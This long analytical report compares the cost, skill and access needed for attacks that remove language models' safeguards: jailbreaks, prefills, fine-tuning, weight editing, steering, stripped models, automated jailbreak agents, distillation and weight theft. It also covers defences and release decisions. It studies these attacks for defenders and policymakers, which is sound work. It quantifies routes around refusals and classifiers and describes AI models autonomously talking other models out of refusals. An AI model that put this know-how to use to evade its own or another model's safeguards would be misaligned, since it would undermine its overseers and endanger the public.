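The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filtering skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

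Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%, well above chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. TAR's tests used the full set of WMDP questions, which can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

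The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what the study's defences applied after training could resist. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those defences.

The computing for such an attack is still cheap, since a run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier. An attacker who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. *Deep Ignorance* argues that good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the study suggests that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, with help from experts. Nobody has measured this cost directly. If the estimate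 is right, filtering shifts the main expense of an attack from an hour or so of computing to expert work.

An attacker can avoid that expense by putting the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Filtering had removed the facts from the models, but they could still read the summaries, so they answered well. A further defence, which disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

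This weakness is less serious because someone who has already found the right document could often read it without a model's help. The danger is greater when the model can search for documents itself, or when the attacker has the right papers but can't understand or connect them.

The study's models are also far weaker than current ones. They had learned just enough to reach about 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology questions, and they had not been trained to follow instructions. A more capable model might work out some missing facts from the general biology it still knows, so the 10,000-step result may not hold for frontier models.

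Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. Hacking would probably also be hard to filter out, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

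## The ranking

Nobody has run every kind of attack against the same model, so a ranking has to combine measurements from different years and targets. The table does this for seven attacks. Every row except the last describes an attacker who follows a published method but still has to find the wording, examples or settings that work. In the last row, somebody else has already done that work. "Unmeasured" means that no good measurement exists.

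| Attack | Access | Data | Compute | Money | Skill and time | Persistence | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak | A chat or API account | None | None | $102 to $581 on weak models; over $14,200 by the same search on strong ones | 15 minutes to copy one; about 7 hours for an expert to invent one for a strong model | One conversation, until the vendor blocks it | Nearly all, on recent models |
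| System prompt and prefill | An API that allows them, or the weights | None | None beyond running the model | A few cents a request | 45 to 150 minutes on a weak model; unmeasured on a strong one | One request, but easy to automate | From nearly all to a loss of 54 points in mathematics |
| Fine-tuning through an API | An account that the vendor allows to tune | 10 to about 5,000 examples | None | $0.20 in 2023, $50 in 2025; unmeasured on the models now on sale | 10 minutes with a known method | Until the vendor deletes the model | Little loss in exams; accuracy of harmful answers unmeasured |
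| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | The weights | About 50 requests with answers | One data-centre chip for a 70B model; unmeasured for the largest | $0.50 to $25 | Some experience of training; a novice's time unmeasured | Permanent | At least 90% of the exam score with good settings; bad ones can ruin the model |
| Weight editing | The weights | A few hundred requests, no answers | One chip, for 2 to 45 minutes on a small model | 10 cents to $5 | Following technical instructions; a novice's time unmeasured | Permanent | Usually within 2 points; about 21 lost in the worst case |
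| Activation steering | The weights and the software that runs them | A few hundred requests, no answers | Little beyond running the model | Unmeasured | Programming, and trial and error on each model; time unmeasured | One session | The same as editing, if applied throughout the model |
| Ready-made stripped model | The file, or an account with a host | None | Enough to run the model | Nothing for the file | The same as for any open-weight model | Permanent, if downloaded | Depends on the maker; within 1 point for some of the best |

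Several of the gaps are in the skill column, because the researchers who time these attacks are specialists.

Editing a model is cheap, but the first attempt may not work. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one, and ran an automated search of 100 tries for each combination of model and method. Another AI model then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited version still refused. The best edit cut refusals by Google's Gemma 4 31B from 89.3% to 0.6%, but another method left them at 90.1%. A third method lowered the same model's average score on ability tests by 21.4 points. Newer models were not consistently harder to edit than older ones.

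Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused less often than the study's best version. For Qwen3.8-27B, the public version refused 1.4% of requests and the study's best refused 14.0%, while average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of the original's. The gap may exist because Young limited how much an edit could change replies to harmless requests, and the public versions differed more from the originals. Still, somebody who downloads an edited model can get one that refuses less often than one they would make themselves.

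Exam scores can miss changes in a model's judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave original and edited models a betting task that the originals never refused in 10,800 decisions. The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. An attacker who relies on an edited model may therefore get advice that sounds more confident but is no better founded.

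Attackers can also make a model more harmful by accepting a greater loss of ability. When Hossain and colleagues let models lose a fifth of their exam score instead of a tenth, fine-tuning and the other attacks in their benchmark made the models even more harmful.

### Which attacks are cheaper than others

One attack is cheaper than another if it needs no more of any input and less of at least one. With the inputs numbered from 1 to 5 (access, data, compute, money, and skill or time), attack *a* is cheaper than attack *b* if

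*aᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every input *i*, and *aᵢ* < *bᵢ* for at least one

Persistence and ability kept are left out because they describe what the attacker gets, not what the attacker pays.

FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrate the rule. The copied jailbreak took the least time and access, the system-prompt attack took more of both, and the attack that added a prefill took the most. None of them needed data or hardware, so they rank in that order, from least to most demanding.

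The seven attacks in the table form 21 pairs, but the rule ranks only seven of those pairs, all involving attacks on a private copy of an open-weight model. If a version of that model with its safeguards removed already exists, downloading it requires less than a prefill, editing, steering or fine-tuning, because the user needs only to run it. A prefill requires less than editing, steering or fine-tuning, because all four require the ability to run the model, but a prefill needs no data and only a few lines of code.

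The other 14 pairs remain unranked:

| Pair | What the attack named first saves | What the attack named second saves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak / system prompt or prefill | Access | Time, on a model that resists prompts but not prefills |
| Prompt jailbreak / fine-tuning through an API | Access and data | Time, on a well-guarded model |
| Prompt jailbreak / fine-tuning weights, editing, steering or a ready-made model (4 pairs) | Hardware | The search for wording that works |
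| System prompt or prefill / fine-tuning through an API | Access and data | Time, if the tuning method is known |
| Fine-tuning through an API / fine-tuning weights, editing, steering or a ready-made model (4 pairs) | Hardware | The vendor's permission |
| Fine-tuning weights / editing | Number of requests | Harmful answers and a training run |
| Fine-tuning weights / steering | Number of requests, and special software for each session | Harmful answers and a training run |
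| Editing / steering | Special software for each session | Making and storing a changed model |

Some pairs of attacks that can't be ranked in general can be ranked against a particular target. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the copied prompt required less than the system prompt. Better measurements could determine the order of a few more pairs, such as editing and steering. But no measurement could determine whether needing hardware is better for an attacker than needing a vendor's permission, because that depends on which the attacker has.

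An attack that takes more resources can still be the better choice. A prefill takes fewer resources than editing the model, but the attacker must attach it to every request and cannot pass on a changed model. Someone who wants to supply other people has good reason to edit the model instead.

### Cost per use

Putting a price on everything, including labour, turns the partial order into a complete one. With *D* for the discovery cost and *r* for the reuse cost, as before, each of *n* uses costs

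*D* / *n* + *r*

The figures for *D* come mostly from the cases. The expert's seven hours on a strong model cost $1,400 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. The 2025 fine-tuning job cost $50, and ten minutes of a researcher's time brings the total to $83. Editing a 70B model takes up to $5 of computing, and an assumed hour of a specialist's time brings the total to $205. A ready-made model costs nothing to discover.

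For *r*, a long answer from a closed model costs about 4 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price. An answer of the same length from a private copy takes about a minute on a chip that rents for $3 an hour and generates 30 tokens a second, so it costs about 5 cents.

| Attack | *D* | *r* | Cost per use: 1 use | 100 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak for a strong API | $1,400 | $0.04 | $1,400.04 | $14.04 | $0.18 |
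| Fine-tuning through an API, at 2025 prices | $83 | $0.04 | $83.04 | $0.87 | $0.05 |
| Editing a 70B model | $205 | $0.05 | $205.05 | $2.10 | $0.07 |
| Ready-made 70B model | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

For a single question, inventing a jailbreak costs about 28,000 times as much as using a ready-made model, but over 10,000 questions it costs less than four times as much. The cost of discovery therefore deters occasional attackers far more than those who plan heavy use or intend to sell the method.

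The calculation assumes that the attack keeps working. If the vendor blocks a jailbreak after every *N* uses, the attacker has to pay *D* again each time, and the average cost never falls below *D*/*N* + *r*. A vendor that blocked each new jailbreak after 50 uses would keep the average cost at or above $28.04, however many questions the attacker asked. A developer cannot block a jailbreak on a downloaded copy, so attackers can spread the discovery cost over any number of uses and users.

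### How the target changes the order

The same attack can be the obvious choice against one model and a waste of effort against another.

| | Weakly guarded API | Strongly guarded API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | A public jailbreak, copied in 15 minutes | A new jailbreak by an expert, in about 7 hours | A version that somebody else has stripped |
| Next | A system prompt or prefill, in 45 to 150 minutes | A search through combinations of known tricks, for over $14,200 | A prefill, followed by editing or fine-tuning |
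| Most expensive or unavailable | Fine-tuning, for about $50 plus the data, if the vendor sells it | Anything that needs the weights | A new prompt jailbreak, if the model resists prompts well |

An attacker has little reason to look beyond prompts when an API is weakly guarded. Prompt attacks on a strongly guarded API take far more resources, but they may be the only option left, since the vendor keeps the weights and can refuse to sell fine-tuning. The order reverses for an open-weight model, because changing the model can take fewer resources than finding a prompt that works.

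Alibaba's Qwen models show this most clearly. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist three families of prompt jailbreak, one of which adapts to the target's replies. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored 99.5. Among the closed models, available through their owners' APIs, Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, GPT-5 90.2 and Gemini 3 70.4. On this test alone, Qwen looks the safest of the four. But when Young edited Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the same series, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 88.5% to 18.0%. The later Qwen3.8-27B originally refused 89.9%, and anyone can download a modified version that refuses 1.4%.

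Jailbreaking an open-weight model with prompts does not always take more resources than editing or fine-tuning it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, and the 15-minute jailbreak would presumably work as well on a private copy. Prompts require more resources than the other two methods only when the developer has trained the model to resist them, because editing and fine-tuning remove that training.

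### Unequal targets and unequal attackers

All these prices are for getting an answer, and a weak model's answer may be worth nothing. If a share *q* of the answers works, the cost per working answer is

(*D* / *n* + *r*) / *q*

GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, so an attacker would pay for about eight attempts per exploit. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 full exploits in its government test. If its true success rate on such tasks is zero, an attacker who needed an exploit would do better to spend $1,400 on a model that could write one, however little it cost to remove Kimi K3's safeguards.

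This objection rules out comparing a 50-cent attack on an 8B model with a $14,200 attack on Claude Fable 5 as if both gave the attacker the same capability. It matters much less when comparing attacks on one model, where *q* differs only as far as the attacks reduce the model's ability. Readers should therefore use the ranking to compare attacks within one target's column. Before comparing across targets, they need to establish which targets can do the attacker's task.

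An attack can also cost criminals more or less than it costs researchers. Researchers have legal accounts and ready-made software, and some can see a vendor's classifier scores. Criminals may have to buy accounts, replace those the vendor bans, and hide their identity. But they may need only one good answer, whereas FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on 75% of the requests in a domain.

Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit, their prices show only which models are harder to break. They also estimated the cost for a less careful attacker, who fully tests every combination of tricks instead of dropping the poor ones early. That attacker would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much for a first universal jailbreak, for example $719 instead of $102 for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, and about $3,300 instead of $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 was still cheaper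 to break in every domain where the search had succeeded on both models.

The partial order is robust to this kind of error because it depends only on which attack needs more of each input. Making every hour of labour ten times cheaper would not change it. The cost-per-use figures are more sensitive. For a criminal whose time is worth $20 an hour instead of $200, the new jailbreak would cost $140 to discover, the fine-tuning job $53 and the edit $25. Editing would then be cheaper than fine-tuning through an API, the opposite of the earlier result. Bans and the need to stay anonymous would widen that gap, because they raise the cost of attacks through a vendor but don't affect attacks on a private copy.

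### Automation

Most of the skill in these attacks lies in finding something that works, and AI systems increasingly do this themselves. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues had four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, try to talk other models out of their refusals over several turns. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, reports that the attacking models succeeded in 97.14% of cases overall. This overall rate doesn't show how the best-defended targets fared, but it suggests that an attacker no longer needs to be a good persuader.

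AI agents can also invent methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that worked without human involvement, using a library of existing attacks and a way to score new ones. They found algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Some algorithms they developed on small models also worked against an unrelated 70B model. These algorithms use a model's internal calculations, so they help most against open-weight models, where attackers already had methods that required few resources.

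The best evidence on strongly guarded APIs comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026). The paper reports a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers with about $330 of queries and for GPT-5's input classifier with about $210. Both sums are far below FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200, but that bound applies only to searches that don't learn from the target's replies.

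Queries are a small part of the cost, though. The method took months to develop. If that meant 500 hours of specialist work at $200 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $100,000 and the next one $330. Automation has in effect split the cost of discovery into a one-time cost to invent the tool and a low cost each time someone with a copy runs it.

The attack is also conspicuous. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 against GPT-5's, and both runs set off many alarms. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. If a vendor flagged half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 100 flags, an ordinary attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which could easily cost more than the queries. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors look for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one.

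Automation does not always beat expertise either, as OpenAI's very large search for jailbreaks showed.

Falling prices will probably affect some attacks more than others. The price of a prompt jailbreak for a strongly guarded API can fall the most, since nearly all of it pays for skill. Editing a model's weights already costs a few dollars and has automated tools, and a ready-made model is free, so these prices have little room to fall. The price gap between the strongly guarded API and the open-weight model should therefore narrow, unless vendors automate their own testing and detection as quickly. Automation would not give attackers access to weights, which they need for editing.

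### Defences that fail together

Companies place several safeguards around a model in the hope that an attack that gets past one will meet another. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 1%. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, they let through more. For layers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

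*p*₁*p*₂ + φ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where φ is the correlation between their failures. With φ at 0.6, the two layers would let through 6.4% of attacks instead of 1%, and the attacker would need far fewer tries.

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for seven safeguards, ranging from simple text filters to a separate AI model that judges requests and replies. At first they found positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all 15 pairs they could measure, which seemed to show that the safeguards shared a weakness.

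A revised version of the study weakens that conclusion. The researchers found that their attacks on different safeguards could share the same sequence of random choices, which artificially increased the agreement between some of the results. They corrected this and, as a control, ran the same attack repeatedly on a model with no added safeguards. The successes of those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that, and the highest was 0.65. Much of the agreement came from the requests themselves, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguards.

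The layers were still far from independent, and stacking them helped less than hoped. The table shows how often attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B succeeded against six of the safeguards, excluding the AI judge.

| | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% |
| The best of the six safeguards alone | 65% |
| All six: prediction if they failed independently | 14% |
| All six: prediction from the requests on which every safeguard failed separately | 47% |
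| All six: measured on the assembled system | 57% |

The prediction that assumes the safeguards are independent is so wrong mainly because five of the six did almost nothing against this attack. Multiplying the six success rates counts the model's own weakness six times, as if each were a separate obstacle.

Adding the AI judge cut the success rate to 2%, but the judge alone held it to 3%. But when Alotaibi and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite the requests, the model got past the judge in 19% of cases, with about a thirtieth as many tries. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused by any layer on its own.

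Vicuna-7B is small and old, and the other model in the study, Llama 2 7B, is no newer, so these rates are weak evidence about Claude or GPT. More generally, a vendor cannot estimate the resources a jailbreak requires by multiplying the strengths of its layers. If one layer provides most of the protection, beating it takes most of those resources. The seven hours and the $14,200 in the ranking avoid this problem because the UK institute and FAR.AI attacked complete products, so the figures already reflect any failures the layers share.

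## What a closed API prevents

A company that keeps its model's weights secret prevents the cheapest attacks on it. Anyone who has the weights can edit out most of the model's refusals for a few dollars, whereas finding a jailbreak through a strongly guarded API may take an expert seven hours, and the vendor can then block it. Some of the remaining attacks depend on what kinds of access the company sells.

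| Attack | What a closed API does | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | Prevents it | Keeping the weights secret |
| Activation steering | Prevents it | Keeping the weights secret, and not selling steering as a service |
| Fine-tuning without the vendor's supervision | Prevents it | Keeping the weights secret |
| Downloading a ready-made stripped version | Prevents it | Keeping the weights secret |
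| Fine-tuning through the vendor's API | Leaves it to policy | Whether the vendor sells it, to whom and with what checks |
| Prefill | Leaves it to policy | Whether the API lets customers start the reply |
| Hostile system prompt | Leaves it to policy | Whether customers can write their own instructions |
| Prompt jailbreak | Prices it | How much work the vendor puts into its safeguards |

A closed API prevents attacks that require the model's weights, however badly the developer trained the model, because outsiders cannot access the weights. A developer who publishes the weights loses this protection, even if most customers still use the API. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lacks it because its weights are public.

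Vendors can quickly change what access they allow. Anthropic has stopped accepting prefills on its newer models, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, while Google has been adding models that customers can tune. Vendors would find it harder to give up system prompts, because businesses use them to turn a general model into their own product. They treat hostile system prompts much as they treat jailbreaks, accepting the text and trying to make misuse difficult.

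A vendor can keep working to make prompt jailbreaks harder, but it cannot rule them out, because a chatbot has to accept whatever its users type.

### Controls that need a running service

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The institute also notes that honest users benefit from open weights because their data never goes back to the developer and nobody can alter or retire a model they rely on. With a closed API, the logs that help a vendor catch attackers also contain honest users' requests.

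Patching is the simplest of these controls. Anthropic patched the reported Fable 5 bypass within weeks, but the institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI worked to block the old ones. A patch may therefore delay a skilled attacker by only a few hours.

Vendors can also look for patterns across many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 each. A single prompt could pass for ordinary business use, but Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some to individual DeepSeek researchers and detected MiniMax's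 campaign while it was still running.

Anthropic had learned a great deal from its logs, but its bans had achieved less. The developers bought access through proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. MiniMax alone got more than 13 million exchanges.

Losing accounts is a serious obstacle in the ranking, but these proxy networks make it less of one. An ordinary attacker might lose an estimated 3,300 accounts while running the UK institute's automated search for jailbreaks, and one proxy network had six times that many. The network's operators might still refuse such a customer, because a search that sets off thousands of alarms would put their other accounts at risk.

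A provider can also ban users for misuse that needs no jailbreak. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors.

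A request to improve an article is harmless by itself, so refusal training would not stop it. A vendor with logs can see what else the same accounts ask for.

The bans came late, however. The Iranian group's articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale and had never before reported one it considered high-impact. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but operators there got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes another cluster of accounts from Russia.

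Losing ChatGPT would probably inconvenience such groups more than stop them. OpenAI says the two campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Banned users can also return or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had reported on a year earlier and had to ban again. Its operators had also tried other companies' AI video tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so one vendor sees only part of it. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, which should help.

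Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited these most often. This complicates vetted access, since security researchers are among the people who most need a model with fewer restrictions.

Companies nevertheless now rely on vetting customers for access to their riskiest capabilities, as with Mythos 5, Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and the less restricted versions of Gemini 4. Vetting protects less when the public can use a safeguarded version of the same model. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give a stranger much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. A company avoids this problem if it keeps the more capable model off its public API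 altogether.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune, edit or steer it like any open-weight model. Protection against theft is usually measured by the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) defined in a report for RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues estimated which methods different attackers could carry out, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

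*Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains three of the levels. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop advanced cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker says AI companies do not disclose which level they have reached, so outsiders have little basis for estimating the chance of a theft.

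A newer document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029, so level 5 still seems some years away. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead. Until companies reach level 5, a closed API may not prevent a determined state from editing a model's weights.

For most of the attackers in the ranking, though, the protection is close to complete. Somebody with $50 and a new account won't break into a data centre. A thief also needs hardware to run the model, which would cost about $54 an hour for a model as large as Kimi K3, at the chip price assumed earlier. A state or a large criminal group could easily pay that.

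The risk to others from a stolen model depends partly on what the thief does with it. A state has good reason to keep the model to itself, since publishing it would also help its rivals. A criminal group might sell copies, which the API vendor could not recall, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight release.

Thieves could also take the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to training methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. This knowledge is harder to protect than a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. It is less immediately useful to an attacker, who would still have to pay to train a model.

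### Training on a closed model's answers

AI companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor who distills a closed model without permission gets some of its abilities in a model the vendor does not control. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Distillation from a closed model can produce large gains. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a closed Google model. It then solved 15 problems on a 30-problem mathematics competition, up from 8. With so few examples, the training probably brought out ability that the Qwen model already had, so the result does not show that distillation can copy everything a stronger model knows.

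Vendors have complained of distillation on a far larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic accused three companies of distillation in February 2026 and named seven Chinese developers in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, more than nine times the February total for all three companies.

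The US government made similar accusations that month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it makes training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

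Exchange counts measure how much the companies took, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the question because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

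Account controls can slow this kind of copying but probably can't stop it. The agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a vendor blocks one. Some developers have bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) singles out as the harder problem. The buyer never has to contact the vendor, so the vendor has no account to ban.

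An ordinary attacker gains nothing from distillation until somebody publishes the resulting model. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so abilities from a closed API could reach people who want a model without refusals. Dangerous abilities may transfer less well than others. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did badly at writing exploits. One possible reason is that vendors' classifiers block many answers about exploits, leaving fewer to copy.

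### Switching to an open-weight model

The easiest way around a closed API is to use an open-weight model instead. The attacker gives up any capabilities that only the best closed models have. Researchers usually express that difference as a time lag, which they measure by finding the first closed model that scored as well on a test as a given open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the lag with an index of general ability on 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its own general index. To measure hacking ability alone, the UK institute compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Barry's result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

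| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The most capable at each time | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

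The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Barry's later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the tests differ and the lag may be counted differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

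A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would put the true frontier further ahead. Attackers can't use those private models, though, so this matters little to them.

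Attackers who switch may save money. At the developers' advertised prices, the UK institute estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got less far, so its cost is not directly comparable. It occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get it to comply.

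The lag limits how long a closed API can keep an ability away from people who want it without safeguards. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after a time *L*, and somebody publishes a stripped version after a further time *s*, the delay is

*L* + *s*

*L* for hacking was four to seven months by the institute's measure. An edited version of GLM-5.3 was on sale within about a month of the original's release, which suggests a total of up to eight months. For GLM-5.2, *s* was close to zero, because SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

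The institute sees this delay as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. The delay may be longer for the newest abilities. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026, and the institute says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar gains. The institute tested only hacking, so its results give no estimate of the delay for help with biological or chemical weapons.

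## Two release decisions: gpt-oss and Claude Fable 5

A developer can publish a model's weights, sell access through an API, limit access to chosen customers or keep the model to itself. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after testing how dangerous it could make the model. Anthropic began selling access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later because the US government objected to a reported jailbreak. In both cases, the main issue was what an attacker could get from the model that was not already available elsewhere.

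### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers who publish a model's weights usually report how often it refuses harmful requests, but this describes only the version they release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist training data and at least a million dollars for computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

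Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. This version refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI therefore knew before the release that the model's refusals would not stop a capable attacker.

The team then tried to add dangerous skills to the model, using OpenAI's best training methods. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it practice on specialist tasks. They compared the resulting model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

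| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
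| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

In four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. But it fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, so an attacker who paid a few dollars to remove the refusals and gave the model a search tool could probably get much of what OpenAI's expensive attack achieved.

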